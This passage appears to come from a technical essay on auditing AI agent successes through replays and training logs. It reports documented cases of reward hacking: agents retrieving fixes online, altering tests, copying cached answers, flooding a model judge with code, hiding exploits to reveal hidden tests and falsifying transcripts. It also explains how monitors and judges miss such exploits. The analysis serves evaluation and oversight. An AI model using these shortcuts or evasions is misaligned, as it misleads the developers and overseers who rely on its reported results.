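Of the 91 successes that the engineer could judge, 82 (90%) appeared valid under the stricter tests, and 64 of those 82 (78%) succeeded again. Reporting that "64% of successes reproduced" would be misleading, because the first nine losses came from problems with the checker or the record, and those successes may have been valid.

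The counts are also imprecise. Nine false positives among 91 passes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

The result at the third step depends on the audit of the new tests. Suppose the engineer had given each success one unchecked test, 61.9% of those tests were faulty, as in Rajan's experiment, and every faulty test rejected correct work. About 51 of the 82 valid successes would then have failed, and she would have seen around 60 losses instead of 9. She might have concluded that the agent usually cheats.

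The order of the steps also affects the result. If she had started with fresh attempts scored by the original checker, any stable exploits among the nine false positives would probably have passed again, and she would have counted them as reproduced.

For the 18 tasks where the fresh attempt failed, she can restart the agent from the halfway point of the original successful trajectory. If nearly all the continuations pass, the success depended on something the agent did in the first half, and a comparison with the failed attempt may show what it was. If many of them fail, the agent still needed luck in the second half.

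## Training and test logs

Audits and replays test successes one at a time. The log of a whole training run or benchmark test also contains the failures and the earlier versions of the agent, so an engineer can use it to check whether successes were already recurring and which of them look suspicious. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue for reading logs as well as scores because shortcuts and faulty benchmarks can make a score too high or too low, a good score may not predict usefulness, and an agent can take dangerous actions and still pass.

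### What a log needs to hold

A GRPO log is already a record of repeated trials, because the agent makes several attempts at each task before the next update. If a group of n attempts contains c passes, then c(c − 1) of its n(n − 1) ordered pairs of attempts are pairs of passes. Over many groups of the same size, the chance that a success repeats is therefore about

Σ c(c − 1) / ((n − 1) Σ c).

Four groups of eight attempts with 8, 6, 1 and 0 passes give 86 / (7 × 15), or 0.82, even though only 15 of the 32 attempts passed. The engineer can calculate this number without running anything. It applies only to the training tasks and the training checker, and only if a single version of the model made all the attempts in a group.

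The calculation needs the number of passes in every group, including groups that taught the model nothing because every attempt passed or every attempt failed. As noted earlier, many developers discard these groups. If the software writes the log after discarding them, only two of the four groups above remain and the estimate falls from 0.82 to 0.61. With groups of eight, the pass share in such a log can never exceed seven in eight, so a task that the agent passes 99% of the time would appear at about 87%.

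Timeouts, crashes and restarts also belong in the log, since some of them are real failures. The agent's retries within an attempt belong there too, because passing on the first submission is different evidence from passing on the thirtieth.

The log also has to identify the versions of the model, checker, environment and tools, along with the sampling settings and turn limit. If the checker is a language model, the log must include the version of the software that runs it. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) used one model to judge 400 recorded support-desk attempts in August and again in October, after an update to that software. The model received the same requests and replies both times, but its verdict changed on 111 of the attempts. In a training log without version numbers, a shift like this would look like a change in the agent.

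For each attempt, an auditor needs the full prompt and every action with its result, including files opened, version-control commands and network requests. Prompts are easy to overlook. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes an agent in τ-bench's official code whose prompt included real benchmark tasks as worked examples. The researchers found the leak through automated log analysis after they had evaluated the agent.

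Finally, the log should include scores from a check that never affects the reward. Otherwise, it records only results from the checks the agent is being trained to pass.

### Patterns with two explanations

Most suspicious patterns in a log also have an innocent explanation. The table lists each pattern with its innocent explanation and a re-run that would help determine whether that explanation is correct.

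| Pattern | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation | Re-run that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rises while the held-out check stays flat. | The agent is improving at its training tasks, but the held-out set is too small or too different to show it. | The agent is learning what the checker wrongly accepts. | Grade saved attempts from early and late in training with a stricter check. If valid passes became more common, the improvement is real but narrow. |
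| A task jumps from never passing to always passing. | The agent found a missing step, and training reinforced it. | Someone changed the checker or environment, or the agent found an exploit. | Run the model from before the jump with the current checker and environment. If it passes, the agent did not cause the jump. If it fails, grade the new passes with a stricter check. |
| One unusual action spreads across tasks. | The action is a useful technique, such as running existing tests before editing. | The action opens a shortcut that works everywhere. | Remove what the action might exploit, such as a stored answer, but leave the tool working. A large drop in passes on fresh attempts points to a shortcut. |
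| Attempts suddenly get shorter. | The agent has stopped repeating itself, or someone lowered the turn limit. | The agent is skipping part of the work. | Run the models from before and after the change with the same turn limit, and grade both with a stricter check. |
| Passes cluster on one machine or environment version. | Other machines are slow, so correct work times out there. | The favoured machine holds leftover files or answers. | Run fresh attempts on a clean machine with a generous time limit. |
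| Success comes only after many retries. | The agent uses each error message to repair its work. | The agent guesses until the checker accepts something. | Run fresh attempts with the same number of retries, and grade the final work with hidden tests. |

Both explanations can be true at once, and a re-run can only show how much each contributes.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) documents the worrying version of the first pattern. A model earned its reward from an evaluator model's answers to questions about its solutions, and the researchers kept training it long after accuracy had levelled off. Reward continued to rise while accuracy fell sharply, because the model had learned to make the evaluator answer "yes" to wrong solutions. Including the true answer in 1% of the prompts prevented this.

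Training reward and test scores also commonly diverge for innocent reasons. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training runs on one or a few graphics cards, describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, but also a comparison on 36 test samples whose ranking changed when 500 samples were used. At 50% accuracy, a score on 36 problems has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so it can easily stay flat while the agent improves by five. Even a real divergence does not prove an exploit. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the reward for whole attempts rose while the scores of single steps fell, and the agents had become better at recovering from mistakes.

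Gradual improvement can look like a sudden jump in the log if training rarely returns to each task. In the ThinkingBox training described earlier, each step used 18 of 187 tasks, so about ten steps passed between attempts at the same task. An agent could learn a skill gradually over those steps, and the log could still show 0 passes out of 8 followed by 8 out of 8.

*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026), which trains agents to unlearn selected knowledge, includes a check for suspiciously short responses. A language model judged the answers, so a very short refusal might have earned the full reward. Of the 128 training steps, 14 had the maximum average reward, and none of these coincided with a response shorter than 15 tokens. This is good evidence against that loophole, though the researchers acknowledge that it cannot rule out every kind of reward hacking.

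*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes passes that depended on the test environment. Agents that could read files found cached results from earlier evaluations and copied out the expected answers. They scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract-analysis tasks, compared with 68.1% in a clean sandbox without tools. Across six sets of tasks, the runs with copied answers all scored 100%, while the clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. The clean runs removed the agents' tools as well as the files, which may explain some of the drop.

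Replaying the recorded actions could have missed this exploit. Once an agent has read an answer, its next recorded action contains that answer and will pass even on a clean machine. The agent has to find the answer again only if it attempts the task from the start.

When an agent can retry a task, knowing which submission passed helps distinguish repair from guessing. An agent whose guesses each pass with probability 0.05 has a 64% chance of at least one pass in 20 tries, even if it learns nothing from its errors. Repair is the more likely explanation if the chance of passing rises from one submission to the next, whereas a constant chance is also what guessing would produce.

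### Shortcuts in Qwen's software tasks

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) contains one of the most detailed published accounts of shortcuts in a training log. The team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, trained agents to repair real software projects and used tests to decide the reward. It had already deleted later commits from each project's history, because those might contain the fix, and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it.

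An automated review then searched the agent's attempts for seven kinds of behaviour that might lead to a pass without ordinary debugging.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of these attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Reasoning about how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Altering the test set-up or environment | 8.3% | 41.5% |
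| Looking up the fix online | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving an actual solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Changing tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |

Agents rarely retrieved a solution, but this was the only behaviour in the table with a pass rate far above the average. In one case, an agent worked out which change to the project had fixed the problem and requested it directly from GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. Reward training is likely to reinforce retrieval if attempts that use it also score higher than other attempts at the same task.

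The table cannot show whether altering the test set-up helps an agent pass, because it combines tasks of different difficulty. An agent may alter the set-up mainly on tasks that it cannot solve, which would lower the pass rate of those attempts even if the alteration helped. Comparing attempts at the same task would remove this problem.

These shares also overstate deliberate cheating. In one of the Qwen Team's examples of test tampering, an agent working on a Django task noted that it must not modify the tests, then wrote and ran a separate file to reproduce the bug. The file was in the project's test folder and might have affected grading if it stayed there, but many programmers would consider this normal debugging.

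#### Correcting the reward

The Qwen Team then added a monitor to training. It compares each attempt's commands, network requests, version-control operations, file edits and final patch with a list of high-risk patterns, such as opening the original fix on GitHub. When an attempt matches a pattern, the training software penalizes the tokens involved. Between training intervals, an automated reviewer reads new attempts, especially those that passed or triggered the monitor, and adds recurring shortcuts to the list.

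The next table compares training without the monitor and with it. The total pass rate is the sum of the flagged and unflagged passes.

| Benchmark | All passes | Passes that the monitor flagged | Unflagged passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% → 65.7% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 36.5% → 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% → 67.2% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 50.7% → 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0% → 50.4% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 33.4% → 50.3% |
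| Average | 68.8% → 61.1% | 28.6% → 0.6% | 40.2% → 60.5% |

The model trained without the monitor passed the tests about eight percentage points more often, but more than 40% of its passes involved a flagged shortcut. A developer who looked only at the tests would have chosen this model. During its training, the pass rate could stay high while unflagged passes fell sharply late in the run.

Unflagged passes rose from 40% to 61% mostly because the monitored agent made unflagged attempts more often, so the rise does not necessarily mean that it is better at repairing software. Without the monitor, 38% of attempts triggered a flag, and about 65% of the rest passed. With the monitor, almost no attempts triggered a flag, and about 61% of the rest passed. The unmonitored agent may also have used shortcuts mainly on harder tasks, in which case the 65% overestimates its repair ability.

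The monitor used in training also classified which passes were clean. If the agent had learned a shortcut that the monitor misses, the results would look just as good. To check for this, one could run both models without network access or project history, which would remove the known shortcuts, and have reviewers who were not involved in training read a sample of the passes.

#### Tasks that never pass

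The Qwen Team also had an AI agent inspect each task's instructions and tests, and found that tasks with no passes were much more likely to be defective than tasks with many. One task's instruction was five words about deleting a dataset, but its test required a message with a spelling mistake, so a correct program would fail. If an agent suddenly began to pass a task like this every time, an engineer should ask where it had seen the misspelled message.

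### An agent that overwhelmed its checker

Gaia2 is a benchmark of tasks on a simulated smartphone, such as searching a calendar or rescheduling a meeting. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) also used its checker as a training reward in *GAIA2*. The checker compares the agent's state-changing actions with a reference list. Fields such as an email's identifier must match exactly, and a language model checks whether free text has the right meaning.

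In the search tasks, the only state-changing action is the message that gives the user the answer, so the reward depended heavily on the language model judge. During training, the agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complicated code, which the judge could not assess properly, so it passed them. In one task, the agent had to name the contact with the most calendar events. It reasoned that it could now count the events, then sent the user a message with template code in place of the name.

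Froger and colleagues added another model-based check that assessed the style of a message regardless of the task. In follow-up experiments, this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking.

Here, one unusual action had spread across tasks. A log of the messages would show this easily, and a chart of their length or the proportion of code in them might have revealed the problem before anyone checked an answer. The Qwen Team saw a related change in agents that built web pages, which wrote longer and longer code to raise their scores when judges looked only at source code and screenshots. When the judge operated the page in a browser instead, output length stayed stable and test scores were higher.

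On 450 ordinary attempts labelled by hand, 99% of those the Gaia2 checker passed were correct, compared with 53% of those a language-model judge alone passed. But a checker's error rates can change as the agent learns, so developers need to measure them again on attempts from late in training.

### One test log, three time horizons

How evaluators treat cheating can greatly change a benchmark result, even when everyone agrees on what happened. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, encountered this in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks.

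METR expresses a model's ability as a 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that this is the time a person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time, not how long the agent can run. An agent is therefore unreliable on tasks of that length.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

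| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Assumption about the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures. | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | It would have failed without cheating. |
| Discard them. | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | It would have done as well as on its other attempts. |
| Count them as successes. | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable | Its exploits are as good as solutions. |

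Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times, passing honestly three times, failing honestly three times and cheating four times. Its pass rate is 30% if cheats count as failures, 50% if they are discarded, and 70% if they count as successes. If it had cheated on all ten attempts, discarding them would leave no data. This happened on several of METR's long tasks, which are the most informative for a capable model. That is why the middle interval, which discards cheats, is so wide.

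METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark results to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors. Counting cheating as failure is a sensible rule for reporting valid successes, but it may understate what the agent could do without cheating. To measure that, METR would have to close the exploits and rerun the affected tasks.

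In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand the test's scorer, not to steal answer keys. Agents also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, so a log can be trusted only if it is stored where the agent cannot change it.

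### What model judges miss

Long logs take too much time to read in full, so researchers often use a language model to look for problems. How well this works depends on what they give the model and what they tell it to check.

Mohammadi tested this with a simulated support desk where the correct procedure is known exactly. The test set contained 100 correct attempts and 300 with one inserted fault each, such as issuing a refund without first checking whether the customer was eligible. A model with 14 billion parameters judged each attempt using only the customer's request and the agent's final reply.

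Four of the six fault types left the reply unchanged, so the judge received the same input as it did for the matching attempts without a fault. It therefore flagged both equally often, at rates between 34% and 76% depending on the fault. The rates on faulty attempts alone would suggest moderate success, but Mohammadi's paired discrimination score, which subtracts the flag rate on the matching correct attempts, is zero for all four types.

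When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct attempts. With only 100 correct attempts tested, however, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if only 5% of the attempts in real logs contained faults, nearly half of its flags could be wrong.

The step-checking judge was also bad at checking the final reply. In 50 attempts, Mohammadi added an invented promise or claim to an otherwise correct reply. The judge caught one wording in all 8 attempts that used it, but caught the other three wordings in only 1 of 42 attempts. It approved a reply telling the customer that the agent had cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appeared in the record. An auditor should therefore check the steps and the reply separately.

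Inserted faults may differ from agents' real mistakes. Mohammadi also had the 14-billion-parameter model act as the agent in 60 attempts. A rule-based checker found 13 faulty attempts, and the agent had stopped too early in all of them. The step-checking judge caught only 6 of these, while the judge that saw only the reply caught 11. But the reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the 47 attempts that the checker passed, compared with 4 for the step-checking judge. Neither judge could safely replace a checker that reads the final records.

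For some tasks, a judge cannot tell from the transcript whether the agent succeeded. In the preliminary study *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent make repeated changes whose success depended on simulated users outside its environment. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of them brought none. The strongest transcript-based judge read the full work, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts, but 44% of the changes it accepted made the result worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements.

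These false acceptances disappeared on another task, where the judge could verify success from the work itself, so the judge's ability was not the main problem. For a refund or a hotel booking, the log needs to include the final state of the records, because the agent's account of them may be wrong.

### What published logs leave out

Outsiders usually see only the logs that a developer chooses to release. Verma points out that published training results come mostly from the small share of runs that worked. This selection can make a method look better even when every published number is accurate. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a median standard deviation of 1.5 points between benchmark runs. With that much variation, the best of ten runs would score about 2.3 points above the average by chance alone. To interpret a single released log, a reader therefore needs to know how many others exist.

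Confidentiality also limits what evaluators can publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions or tone, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information.

According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR argues that a thorough outside investigation requires not only complete transcripts but also permission to run the models in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for earlier incidents. Running the models matters most for reproducibility, because a transcript records a single attempt and measuring how often the result recurs requires new ones.

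An agent's written reasoning may not reveal why it acted. One of the agents that found the cached answers in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* wrote that it would output the expected text exactly, but the Gaia2 agent described an ordinary plan to count calendar events before it sent the code that fooled the judge. An admission in the log is therefore useful evidence of an exploit, but a log without one is only weak evidence that the agent did the work honestly.

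If a developer penalises an agent for writing about the grader, the agent may stop writing about it but continue to exploit it. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI does not train against its models' written reasoning, because such training would put pressure on them to hide their intentions. It also warns that future models that show fewer signs of misconduct may have learned to avoid detection.

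A better test of a suspected cause of an agent's success is to remove it and run the agent again. If the agent still passes as often, its success did not depend on that cause, regardless of what the agent wrote.
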